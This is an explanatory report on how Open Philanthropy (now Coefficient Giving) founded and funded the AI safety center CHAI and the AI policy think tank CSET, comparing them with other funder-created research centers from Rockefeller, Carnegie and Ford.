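# Research Centers Founded by Their Funders: CHAI, CSET and the Philanthropic Creation of AI Safety and AI Governance Institutions

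## The funder, the two centers and how a founding grant works

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University are research centers that work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). CHAI was founded in 2016 and CSET in 2019, both with money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy backed the computer scientist Stuart Russell to build CHAI, and Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the US intelligence agencies, to build CSET. A funder-initiated center is one that a funder and a chosen person agree to create without an open application. Such centers raise the question of how much say a donor keeps over an institution that would not exist without the donor's money.

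### The funder

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz launched a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and looked for advice on how to give their money away. They met GiveWell, which searches for the most effective charities, and the two groups started GiveWell Labs, a project to work out which problems a donor with billions of dollars should take on. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019 and became Coefficient Giving in 2025. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants. It now has more than 150 staff.

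Good Ventures, by contrast, has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an introduction to a conversation with Tuna, notes. Open Philanthropy did the work that program staff do inside an ordinary foundation. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the organization as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. Other donors have since joined. They accounted for more than $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy made the founding grants to CHAI and CSET in the earlier period, when it worked mainly for one couple.

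Coefficient Giving LLC employs the people who investigate grants but generally pays none itself. It sends recommendations to organizations that hold the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists these as the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity named Coefficient Giving Advisors, a social welfare organization named the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and several donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity, which makes grants from them on the donor's advice). *What Open Means to Us* describes the same arrangement under Coefficient Giving's old name, Open Philanthropy. The paying organization does the legal checks and gives the final approval, but more than 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient Giving's leadership has conditionally approved have gone through, and grantees themselves asked for most of the exceptions. Coefficient Giving therefore makes the decision in practice,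 and it is fair to call Open Philanthropy the funder of both centers even though the money came from elsewhere.

The donors are also close to that decision. Tuna chairs the board of managers of Coefficient Giving LLC, and Moskovitz sits on it with Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and Elie Hassenfeld. Tuna also had a role in approving individual grants. Open Philanthropy gave its program officers, who run its giving in particular fields, a rule of thumb for how much they could grant without convincing her and Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization. Up to 40 percent of an officer's grantmaking could go to grants that might not persuade the two, as long as they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. Another 10 percent was "discretionary" and needed to pass only some basic checks. That left about half that had to fully persuade them.

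### Why it came to fund work on AI

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by three criteria: how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money others already spend on it, and how much more progress additional money could bring. From 2013, its staff applied these criteria to what they called global catastrophic risks. The most extreme of these are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy added work on advanced AI to its portfolio in 2015 and made it a major priority the next year. This work has two branches. AI safety is the technical study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and policies that governments and companies can use to steer the technology.

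Coefficient Giving (2025) argues for philanthropy in AI safety on the grounds that competition leads companies to spend too little on it. A company that builds a more capable system is rewarded immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall mostly on other people. In 2015 few other philanthropists were thinking seriously about the problem. Berger recalls in his 2026 letter that the field was so small that the money went mainly to training programs and early-stage research centers, and that grantees had a lot of freedom to explore. He adds that he was at first skeptical that the work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed.

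### The two centers

CHAI began in August 2016 as a group of professors around Russell, co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. The center studies how to build AI systems whose objectives fit human values. The research topics Open Philanthropy listed at the launch included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and how to specify goals in terms that nobody can fully define, such as "health". Russell's seven original collaborators already held university posts: Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, two computer scientists at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. Russell expected the center to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and, with full funding, eventually about $7 million a year. The founding grant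 was $5,555,550 over five years.

Unlike CHAI, CSET is a think tank that produces analysis and advice for policymakers. It is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and currently studies how AI, advanced computing and biotechnology affect national and international security. Georgetown University announced it on February 28, 2019, with a founding grant of $55 million, ten times the size of CHAI's, and described it as the largest center in the United States on AI and policy. Matheny, the founding director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the US intelligence community. Dewey Murdick, who joined at the start as director of data science, later led the center until September 2025. Helen Toner then took over, on an interim basis according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025); CSET's *Helen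 Toner*, her current staff profile, lists her as executive director. She was also on the founding team and had previously been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. On taking the post, she described a "50-person team" of analysts, data specialists, operations staff and external affairs staff, as quoted in CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice in the AI safety*. CSET also gives its own research grants, through a program that Toner used to run.

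### From first conversation to renewal

In active grantmaking, the funder decides what project should exist and finds people to carry it out. In responsive grantmaking, which GiveWell's *Challenges of passive funding* (2013) calls "passive funding", the funder chooses which of other people's proposals to fund.

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees themselves and only occasionally hold an open call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual course of a grant. The durations it gives are recent, but what Open Philanthropy published about the two founding grants fits the same outline.

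To start a grant, a program officer, or another staff member acting as "grant investigator", talks to someone who looks promising, writes a short note and asks senior colleagues whether to go on. For a center, the conversations can last years. Open Philanthropy discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times before 2016, but they discussed a new center in concrete terms only after the funder made AI a priority that year.

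Then the investigator and the prospective leader work out a plan and a budget, covering what the leader wants to do, what might go wrong, and how the work would change with a smaller or larger grant. An investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time, though complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. The grant may not cover everything the leader wants to do. CHAI's founding grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, less than Russell's estimate for the first year alone.

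The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who usually decide within a week or two. The CHAI write-up included a testable forecast of a 50 percent chance that, two years on, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Even odds on such a modest outcome suggest that Open Philanthropy considered the grant quite uncertain.

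Once a grant is approved, the money goes to the center's host, which is the university or other institution that legally employs the center's staff and receives its grants. Open Philanthropy recommended its 2016 grant "to UC Berkeley", and Good Ventures records a later grant as going to CSET "via Georgetown University". In 2024, the median wait between formal approval and payment was 50 days for American universities and 22 days for other American nonprofits.

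The host university also takes part of the grant for indirect costs, or overhead, such as the buildings, accounting, legal advice and administration used by many projects. Coefficient Giving caps this charge at 10 percent of direct costs for universities and usually at 15 percent for other organizations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes the university limit as non-negotiable. At 10 percent, CSET's $55 million would divide into exactly $50 million for the center's work and $5 million for Georgetown, and CHAI's $5,555,550 into $5,050,500 and $505,050. These even splits suggest that the funder was already using the 10 percent figure when it set both grants, though its public descriptions of them give no breakdown. A low cap leaves more of each dollar for the researchers, but the university pays the difference if housing a center costs more than the cap allows.

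How freely the center can spend its part depends on the type of grant. A project grant pays for a named purpose, and the grantee must ask the program officer before making significant changes to the budget or activities. The grantee must also return any money left at the end date or obtain an extension. General support, by contrast, may be spent on any part of the grantee's work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 for CHAI to spend on research by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, which is effectively a project grant. The $8 million that CSET received in January 2021 was for general support, although Good Ventures added that it was meant "particularly" for work on security and AI. General support for a university center is more restricted than for an independent charity, because the university receives the money but may spend it only on the center. The Hewlett Foundation's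 *Georgetown University*, the record of its smaller 2024 grant to CSET, classes the gift as "General Support/Program" for this reason.

When a new center starts hiring, the length of its funding matters as much as the amount. Open Philanthropy expected that five years of support would make it easier for Russell to recruit. It also said that the CSET grant was so large partly because a new center needs time to get started. CSET did some of its hiring before its public launch. When Open Philanthropy published its case for the grant, Matheny had already assembled a team that included a former CIA specialist on Chinese science and a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, and Open Philanthropy cited the quality of that team as one reason for the grant.

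Supervision is light while the grant runs. Coefficient Giving does not ask for formal written reports by default. The investigator checks in by telephone or with a short form, commonly every six months. Some of the paying organizations require reports for legal purposes, but Coefficient Giving's staff typically do not see these or use them in renewal decisions. In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2015) described the funder's intended role as closer to a board member's than a manager's, asking periodically about progress and deferring to the grantee on most details.

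As a founding grant nears its end, the investigator opens a new inquiry into whether to renew it, much like the original one but with more attention to what the center has done since. The renewal can be larger than the first grant. CHAI's founding grant ran for five years from August 2016, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $11,955,246 for another five, about twice the first amount, to expand research and student training. The funder can also add money before a grant runs out, as it did with the $8 million for CSET, which came two years into a five-year founding grant.

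## What makes a research center funder-initiated

A founding grant goes through the same conversations, investigation and approval whether the funder looked for someone to build a center or a professor arrived with a finished plan. Most new centers also depend on one large early gift. Neither the grant process nor the size of the gift is therefore enough to show who started a center. Four tests, applied separately, work better.

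### Four tests

The proposal test is about who first suggested a particular center, with a subject and a rough form. Wanting more research on a problem doesn't count, since a funder may want that for years without having any institution in mind.

The leader test is about who picked the person in charge. The funder counts as having picked the leader if its money depended on a particular person running the center, even if that person also thought of the center. The university counts as having picked the leader if it received the money first and then advertised the post or appointed one of its own professors.

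The existence test is whether the center would have come about without the grant. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence is indirect, such as what other money the founders could have raised and what they planned to do if the grant fell through. Even if the center would not have existed, its research might still have been done, because professors who fail to get a center usually carry on with smaller grants. A grant may also only make a center open sooner than it otherwise would have, so the answer can depend on the date considered.

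The budget test measures the share of a center's first budget that the grant covered. The result depends on whether "budget" means what the center spent, what its founders hoped to spend, or all the money its members held, including grants they won before the center existed.

These tests can give different answers for the same center. If a professor sends an unsolicited plan to a single foundation and the foundation pays for everything, the center counts as funder-initiated on the existence and budget tests but not on the other two. The foundation could close the center by withdrawing its money, but the design came from the professor. If a foundation thinks up an institute, hires its director and then persuades five other donors to share the cost, it has shaped the institute but has little financial power over it. Judging how much say a donor keeps therefore requires looking at both its financial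 power and its power to shape the center.

### CHAI

Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and it saw a university center as a way to do that. It expected a center to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about safety and perhaps move into the field, and to let people already working on safety spend more time on it. It also expected a well-funded center at a major university to help establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy was studying how new academic fields get built at the time, and its impression was that successful philanthropists had very often built them by funding new academic centers.

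None of these reasons depends on Berkeley or Russell, so the funder had its own general case for creating an academic center, whatever Russell may have suggested.

The history of the talks does not show who suggested this particular center. Open Philanthropy says that the talks before 2016 concerned a grant for "Professor Russell's work" and that those about a center became concrete only later. The early talks may have been only about Russell's research, with Open Philanthropy raising the idea of a center when it was ready to spend more. Or Russell may have wanted a center for some time, and the funder took up the idea when its priorities changed. In either case, the funder's decision to prioritize AI determined when the center opened.

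Open Philanthropy also got ideas from Russell. Its overview of the cause, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists him among the senior computer scientists whose conversations with its staff it had published. He also sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a press article on the CHAI grant, the institute had helped win Karnofsky over to the cause. Open Philanthropy therefore learned about the problem partly from Russell, whom it later paid to work on it. This makes it harder to treat the center as purely the funder's idea, even if the funder was the first to mention a center.

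In one sense, Open Philanthropy clearly chose CHAI's leader, because it based its case for the grant partly on Russell himself. But he was a tenured professor with his own research program, and there is no sign that the funder compared him with other candidates.

The best evidence on the existence test is Open Philanthropy's understanding that Russell did not intend to announce such a center unless he had a large amount of new money. This is the funder's account of Russell's intentions, and funders like to believe their grants make a difference. But Berkeley staff reviewed the text before Open Philanthropy published it, so a clear misunderstanding of his intentions is unlikely. Open Philanthropy also knew of no other donor that would consider giving the center substantial support in the near future.

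Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for an Expedition grant, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The final deadline for proposals was January 2017, and Open Philanthropy expected a decision at least a few months after that. It understood the competition to be severe and set the size of its own grant without waiting. Spread evenly, the federal money would have come to $0.7 million to $1 million a year, close to the $1.1 million a year from Open Philanthropy. Without Open Philanthropy's founding grant, there would very probably have been no CHAI in 2016, but if Russell had won the federal grant, he could perhaps have announced a similar center in 2017 or later.

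The research did not depend on the founding grant in the same way, because it was already under way. In August 2016, the month of the launch, Russell and other researchers published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the topics planned for the center. Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that the Future of Life Institute had funded the earlier work. The founding grant added a name, a budget and a training program.

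The budget test has to account for the three other sources of money that Open Philanthropy listed for Russell and his students: about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity; about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute; and about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder.

If all of this money had gone to the center, the founding grant would have been 72 percent of the total. Counting only five years of the Leverhulme money, to match the length of the founding grant, raises the share to 80 percent. Spread evenly over five years, the founding grant covers between 56 and 74 percent of the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the center could spend in its first year, but only 16 percent of the $7 million a year that he hoped to reach later.

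Conn wrote that the Open Philanthropy grant would "primarily" fund the center and listed the Future of Life Institute and the defense agency as its other funders. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from a program that funded other work of Abbeel's, named the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. These descriptions make the center's funding look more varied than it was. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell had already committed most of the older money or soon would. The founding grant was the only new money on the list, so the center depended on it more than a share of 70 or 80 percent suggests.

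Apart from its cautious forecast, Open Philanthropy expressed no doubts in print about the CHAI grant. It published a longer argument for CSET, along with a list of worries.

### CSET

Open Philanthropy made its case for the $55 million CSET grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected calls for government action on AI to become more frequent as research advanced. Major spending decisions or new regulation could then make the technology much safer or much more dangerous, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy concluded that it was worth paying to have policymakers well advised before those decisions came up.

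Open Philanthropy also thought that existing advice had the wrong emphasis. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had argued in his report *Technology Roulette* that national security officials pay too much attention to technological superiority. Being ahead of rivals does not prevent accidents or what Danzig called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and cannot be found in any of its parts. His example was the First World War, which he thought emerged from the way countries had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy agreed, and feared that a single-minded race for superiority in AI would make accidents and arms races more likely. It had already paid for outreach about Danzig's report, so it had identified this gap and spent money on it separately from its support for CSET.

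Matheny had reached a similar view while working in government. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled making high-stakes decisions about new technologies with less data and analysis than he wanted, often because time was short or he couldn't reach the right experts. He wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the analysis he had lacked. He also said policymakers' demand for work on AI had grown much faster than think tanks could supply it. Matheny stressed a general shortage of analysis, while Open Philanthropy was particularly worried about officials who equate security with being ahead.

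Open Philanthropy listed four risks:

- The grant might be premature. Advice on emerging technology is hard to give at any time, and the benefits and dangers of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood.
- CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter and so bringing on regulation too early. Open Philanthropy thought that heavy government involvement could be damaging at that stage. It believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully.
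- Matheny might leave. In that case Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support for the center's plans.
- Any new organization meets serious obstacles, and many of them are hard to predict.

It made the grant anyway, as an "excellent bet" under what it calls hits-based giving, a policy of accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

The worry about premature regulation matters for the existence test because it only makes sense if Open Philanthropy believed that CSET would noticeably increase Washington's attention to AI and security. A donor that thought the center would open anyway would have had little reason to worry. Open Philanthropy also called the grant the best chance it could expect for some time to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of in its AI work, which implies that it saw no comparable project about to start.

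Without the grant, Matheny might still have built a modest program somewhere, since other Washington think tanks had begun to work on the subject and his reputation could have attracted other donors. But a think tank of CSET's size is unlikely to have opened in 2019. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that the gift was the largest Open Philanthropy had ever made, and few donors could have matched it for a new institution with no track record.

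The budget test is simpler for CSET than for CHAI. The grant averaged $11 million a year, and neither Georgetown nor Open Philanthropy named another donor at the launch. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Toner that summer, he described the grant as having set up the center "in part", but Open Philanthropy evidently covered nearly all of the center's costs in its first years.

It is harder to say who proposed the center. Toner gave a first-hand account of CSET's origins in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Asked how CSET got started when so many people have ideas for institutes, she cited the demand in Washington for reliable information about AI, Matheny's availability to lead the center, and Georgetown's willingness to host it. She did not mention the money in that answer, though Wiblin had brought up the $55 million at the start of the interview.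 She also did not say whose idea the center was. She had heard about the opening while living in Beijing, after leaving Open Philanthropy, when the plan was probably well advanced, and she described it as a chance to work with Matheny and at Georgetown.

The dates also show that the planning of CSET overlapped with the decision to fund it. Toner said in the interview, published in July 2019, that she had spent the past six to nine months setting the center up, which puts the start of her work around the end of 2018. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's recommendations for 2018. Good Ventures later called CSET a think tank "incubated by Open Philanthropy's January 2019 support", which suggests that the money came first, but the January date marks only the formal award.

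Georgetown, at least, was not the source of the idea. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the launch announcement, reports that the university won the center over several other highly ranked universities. Joel Hellman, dean of the School of Foreign Service, told The Hoya that Georgetown's networks had attracted "the group working on this", and Matheny spoke of what "drew us to Georgetown". A group that included Matheny evidently planned the center and then chose a university to house it. Georgetown had received only one earlier grant from Open Philanthropy, $250,000 for work on marijuana legalization and health, so the two had no history of working together on AI. These statements do not show whether anyone from Open Philanthropy belonged to the group.

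Later descriptions differ on who deserves credit for CSET. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an assessment by another donor-advisory organization, lists CSET among the organizations Matheny had started. Good Ventures' word "incubated" implies a larger role for the grant. Both can be right, since one person can conceive and build an institution that a funder makes possible.

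### Harder cases

A funder can also start a center without choosing its leader beforehand. The Leverhulme Trust held a competition for new research centers, and one of the winners was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Trust set the rules, but the applicants chose the subject, wrote the plan and proposed the people who would run the center. The center would probably not have opened without the Trust's award, but it falls outside the usual meaning of funder-initiated because the application process was open.

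The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, went much further with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. The foundation created the institute itself, without needing a professor to propose it. A foundation that starts an institute from nothing has to choose its leaders or appoint the people who will. Of the six centers compared here, the Ada Lovelace Institute is the clearest case of a funder-initiated center.

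Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is an intermediate case. In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation made grants to Berkeley, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build up research on cybersecurity policy. The foundation chose the subject and the universities, and each university designed its own program and chose who would lead it. Hewlett initiated the work at all three universities, and Berkeley responded by creating a center.

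LawZero is at the other end. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, set up the nonprofit in 2025 to work on safer AI systems. The project was his, he leads it, and several donors funded its launch. It could not have opened at its present size without philanthropy, but losing any one donor would probably not have stopped it.

| Center | Who proposed it | Who chose the leader | Would it exist without the main grant? | Main donor's share of first budget |
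|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The funder | The funder | No | Most |
| CSET | Unclear: the funder and Matheny both saw the need | The funder backed one named person | Very unlikely at that size | Nearly all |
| CHAI | Unclear: the funder had a general case for such centers | The funder backed one named person | Unlikely in 2016, possible later | About 55 to 80 percent |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | The funder chose the subject, Berkeley the center | Berkeley | Unlikely in that form | Most |
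| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | The funder held a competition, applicants designed the center | The applicants | Unlikely in that form | Most |
| LawZero | Bengio | Bengio | Probably, with other donors | Split between several |

### Where CHAI and CSET fall

Funder initiation is a matter of degree. Five of the six centers in the table probably would not exist without one funder's money, but only at the Ada Lovelace Institute did the funder clearly control the idea, the leadership and the budget. Reporting how a center does on each test is therefore more accurate than calling it funder-initiated or not.

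CSET is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute on this scale. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of its funding, tied that support to one person, and had independently worried about the gap in advice. Most of the staff took jobs that did not exist before the grant. CHAI is lower on the scale. Russell and his colleagues had university posts, older grants and a line of research that would have continued, and Russell had applied for a similar amount of federal money. Both centers still count as funder-initiated because in each case the funder arranged the grant privately with a person it wanted to back, and no one else could apply.

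The main uncertainty is the proposal test, and it matters more for CSET than for CHAI. Open Philanthropy described the order of events for CHAI, and Russell had his research agenda before the money came, whoever proposed the center. Open Philanthropy's case for the CSET grant contains no such history. If Matheny came to Open Philanthropy with a plan for a think tank, CSET began much as LawZero did, as one person's project, but with a single donor. If Open Philanthropy decided that Washington needed such a think tank and recruited Matheny to run it, CSET began much like the Ada Lovelace Institute, but with a university as host. Toner's previous job at Open Philanthropy and its earlier spending on Danzig's report fit the second version somewhat better, while Matheny's account of what he had lacked in government fits the first.

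## Centers founded by Rockefeller, Carnegie, Ford and Sloan

American foundations have paid to create research centers for more than a century, often around a person they had chosen. Open Philanthropy drew on some of that history in its case for CHAI, writing that founding academic centers was "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields". That claim can be checked against the records of earlier centers.

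### The argument from history

In 2016 few academics worked on AI safety, and it had no settled place in computer science. Other funders had started with subjects in a similar position and ended up with established disciplines, and most had paid for a center along the way. A funder that wanted the same for AI safety therefore had some reason to pay for a center too. Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for the grant, including its high opinion of Russell, so its decision did not depend on this precedent.

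The historical claim in the CHAI case rested on an "impression" from an unfinished investigation. Luke Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for it and published the results as Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* in April 2017, eight months after CHAI opened. He reached a broader conclusion, that most of the obvious ways to build up a young academic field "often work", and he listed centers alongside workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and requests for proposals, without ranking them.

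Bioethics, the field Muehlhauser studied most thoroughly, best supports the case for centers. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the field's first major institute. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for another, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown, the university that would later host CSET, with a gift of $1,350,000, according to Georgetown's announcement. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and its early hires wrote two of the field's most influential documents, the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent required one. Muehlhauser thought early funders had probably played a major role in this change, spending $10 million to $20 million in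 total.

The American centers were also ready to meet a demand for advice that they had not created. Robert Baker argues, in the history of American medical ethics on which Muehlhauser relies, that the American Medical Association had stopped making authoritative statements on ethics. When courts and government commissions needed advice, they turned to the new bioethicists. In Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority, bioethicists remained second-tier advisers.

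A scholar, Henry Manne, founded the first law-school center in law and economics, which uses economic analysis to study legal rules. He started it at Miami, then moved it to Emory and later to George Mason University. The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the subject from him and was its largest funder for decades. Between 1986 and 1989, Olin-funded programs and centers opened at eight universities, including Stanford, Columbia and Georgetown. Manne was also known for his short courses, and by 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one.

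Other fields grew without much help from centers. The American environmental movement and the campaigns for animal welfare expanded mostly through many small donors. They show that a field can grow without relying on a few large gifts, but they were advocacy movements, so they are weak evidence about how to establish a subject in universities.

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety. The older foundations' centers are less similar in subject, but their histories are more informative about how the founders picked a leader and a host and what happened to the center afterwards.

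### Rockefeller: Johns Hopkins and Yale

In 1915 William Welch, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, and Wickliffe Rose, a veteran of public health campaigns, sent the Rockefeller Foundation their proposal for training public health professionals. The following year the foundation gave Johns Hopkins $267,000, and the university founded its School of Hygiene and Public Health with Welch as the first director. Welch had also led the effort to secure the money, according to Johns Hopkins's Chesney Archives. The school, now the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, describes itself in its timeline *Our First Century* as the world's first independent school to grant degrees in public health.

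Other universities wanted the money. *The Birth of Public Health Education*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes "jockeying" for it and a disagreement about what such a school should teach. Milton Rosenau, for one, put more weight on practical instruction.

Welch himself seems to have mattered a great deal to the foundation's choice. TIME's *Medicine* quoted the foundation's view that ten years of his work mattered more than "the advantages offered by other universities". The magazine dated the remark to 1920 and put the gift at $7 million. Neither matches the founding, so the quotation may concern later money. It still suggests that the foundation preferred backing a particular person to backing the best-equipped university. Open Philanthropy followed the same principle with Russell and Matheny.

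A center that consists mainly of a few people can also leave its host. The Yale Institute of International Studies, founded in 1935, ran collaborative projects on current foreign policy. Yale's new president, A. Whitney Griswold, thought that scholars should work individually and that the institute should do more detached, historical research. He also bore a grudge because he believed members of the institute had argued against giving him tenure. In April 1951 the institute's director, Frederick Dunn, left for Princeton with five colleagues. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Tiff at Yale Sends 6 Government Teachers to Princeton* attributed the departure to a "squabble" with Griswold. Princetoniana Museum's *The Center of International Studies*, which gives Princeton's account, counts seven associates and dates the end of the Yale institute to 1951.

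Princeton made the group the core of a new Center of International Studies, with Dunn as director. *Other Activities*, a notice published when the center opened, lists $500,000 from the Milbank Memorial Fund and $200,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation among the center's sources of support. Dunn ran the center until he retired in 1961, and Klaus Knorr, who had come with him from Yale, took over.

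This break happened because Yale's president objected to the institute's working methods and its interest in current policy, not because a donor forced it. Donors at another university gave the researchers somewhere to go. A center that advises policymakers from inside a university can lose its place there even while foundations are willing to fund it.

### Carnegie: Harvard's Russian Research Center

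Of these precedents, Harvard's Russian Research Center, which opened on February 1, 1948, is the closest to CSET. A foundation's staff noticed that the government lacked knowledge about a matter of national security, decided that a university center could provide it, and already had a director in mind.

Engerman's *The Rise and Fall of Wartime Social Science* (2011), a draft paper that uses the foundation's archives, traces the center to the United Nations talks on atomic energy. Frederick Osborn, a Carnegie Corporation trustee and member of the American delegation, could not make sense of the Soviet negotiators and asked John Gardner, a psychologist on Carnegie's staff, for help. Gardner visited Washington, found little classified research on Russia, and proposed that Carnegie act at once. By July 1947 he had settled on Harvard, where sociologists, social psychologists and anthropologists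 had just formed a joint department. They believed that their combined fields, newly known as the behavioral sciences, could explain how whole societies worked.

From the start Gardner wanted the director to be Clyde Kluckhohn, an anthropologist who had studied Japanese morale for the government during the war. Harvard had many scholars who knew more about Russia, but according to Engerman none of them had any part in setting up the center, and none of the four members of its founding executive committee knew anything about the country. Carnegie's staff deliberately bet on the method Kluckhohn had used in wartime, which was also their reason for picking Harvard.

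Carnegie first funded Harvard's Russian research center on a trial basis. Engerman puts the first payment at $75,000, with ten times as much promised if the work went well. *Kluckhohn to Quit Lectures For Research*, in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, gives $100,000 and reports that Kluckhohn gave up his regular teaching to run the center. Engerman values a dollar of the early 1950s at almost nine dollars of 2009, which makes the promised $750,000 worth a little under $7 million, slightly more than CHAI's founding grant. *Russian Research at Harvard*, a notice about the new center, says that the Carnegie grant ran until July 1953. CHAI and CSET also received five years of support, but without a trial first.

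According to The Harvard Crimson (1959), the center started with a director, an associate director, six part-time faculty members, two research associates and five graduate students. Adam Ulam, a later director, recalled in the Crimson's *Where the Volga Meets the Charles* that Kluckhohn advised the first staff meeting not to spend too much time on current problems, because the differences between the two countries should be settled within the five years of the grant.

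Kluckhohn assured reporters that the center would be "like any other program at Harvard", but senior staff met the director of central intelligence before it opened. Within two years, Kluckhohn was complaining to Harvard's provost that in some weeks requests from the CIA and other agencies nearly halted the research of six or seven people, more than half the staff.

The Air Force, not Carnegie, funded the center's largest project. Between 1950 and 1954, under a contract worth about $1 million, the center's researchers interviewed Soviet refugees in Germany. The contract was worth more than Carnegie had promised for the whole center. Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Engerman, says that the researchers turned to refugees because they could not get into the Soviet Union, and that the project trained young scholars in Russian. Carnegie's money had created an institution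 that a customer with a larger budget could then use, so the founding donor's share of the money is a poor guide to who influences a center a few years later.

Large team projects in the behavioral sciences for national security agencies declined steeply within about a decade, according to Engerman, largely because funders changed their minds about what scholarship could do for strategy. The center survived and is now Harvard's Davis Center, whose list of directors runs from Kluckhohn, who served until 1954, to the present. The wider field also moved away from its sponsors' purposes. According to the abstract of *The ironies of the Iron Curtain*, the Cold War encouraged the study of Slavic literature and history, which came to dominate many of the field's organizations, and the field took in many scholars with ties to radical politics.

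It is hard to say how much of this the Harvard center caused, because it was not the only such center. The Rockefeller Foundation had been discussing Russian studies with professors at Columbia, and Columbia's Russian Institute trained nearly 170 students between 1946 and 1953, according to the Wilson Center's report of another talk. An American field of Soviet studies would have existed without the Harvard center, though perhaps with less anthropology and psychology.

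### Ford: Resources for the Future

Resources for the Future (RFF) is a Washington institute that studies the economics of natural resources and the environment. A single foundation funded it for a generation and then stopped.

Accounts differ on who had the idea for Resources for the Future (RFF). *Resources for the Future*, an encyclopedia entry, says that the broadcasting executive William Paley set up RFF as a nonprofit corporation to continue resource research, especially to update statistics. The Ford Foundation then borrowed its name and offices for a national conference, and later decided to base its own resource research program there. The geographer Gilbert White, who attended the conference and later chaired RFF's board, said in *Gilbert F. White*, a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, that a couple of dozen participants recommended that Ford establish something like RFF.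 In both accounts, Ford's money turned the idea into a working institute. The first large grant, in 1954, was $3.4 million over five years.

According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, Ford's environmental interests shifted in the 1960s from economic research to lawsuits. One early grant gave $100,000 to a fund that would sue for restrictions on the pesticide DDT. Ford still kept funding RFF, and its support for the institute totaled tens of millions of dollars over about 25 years.

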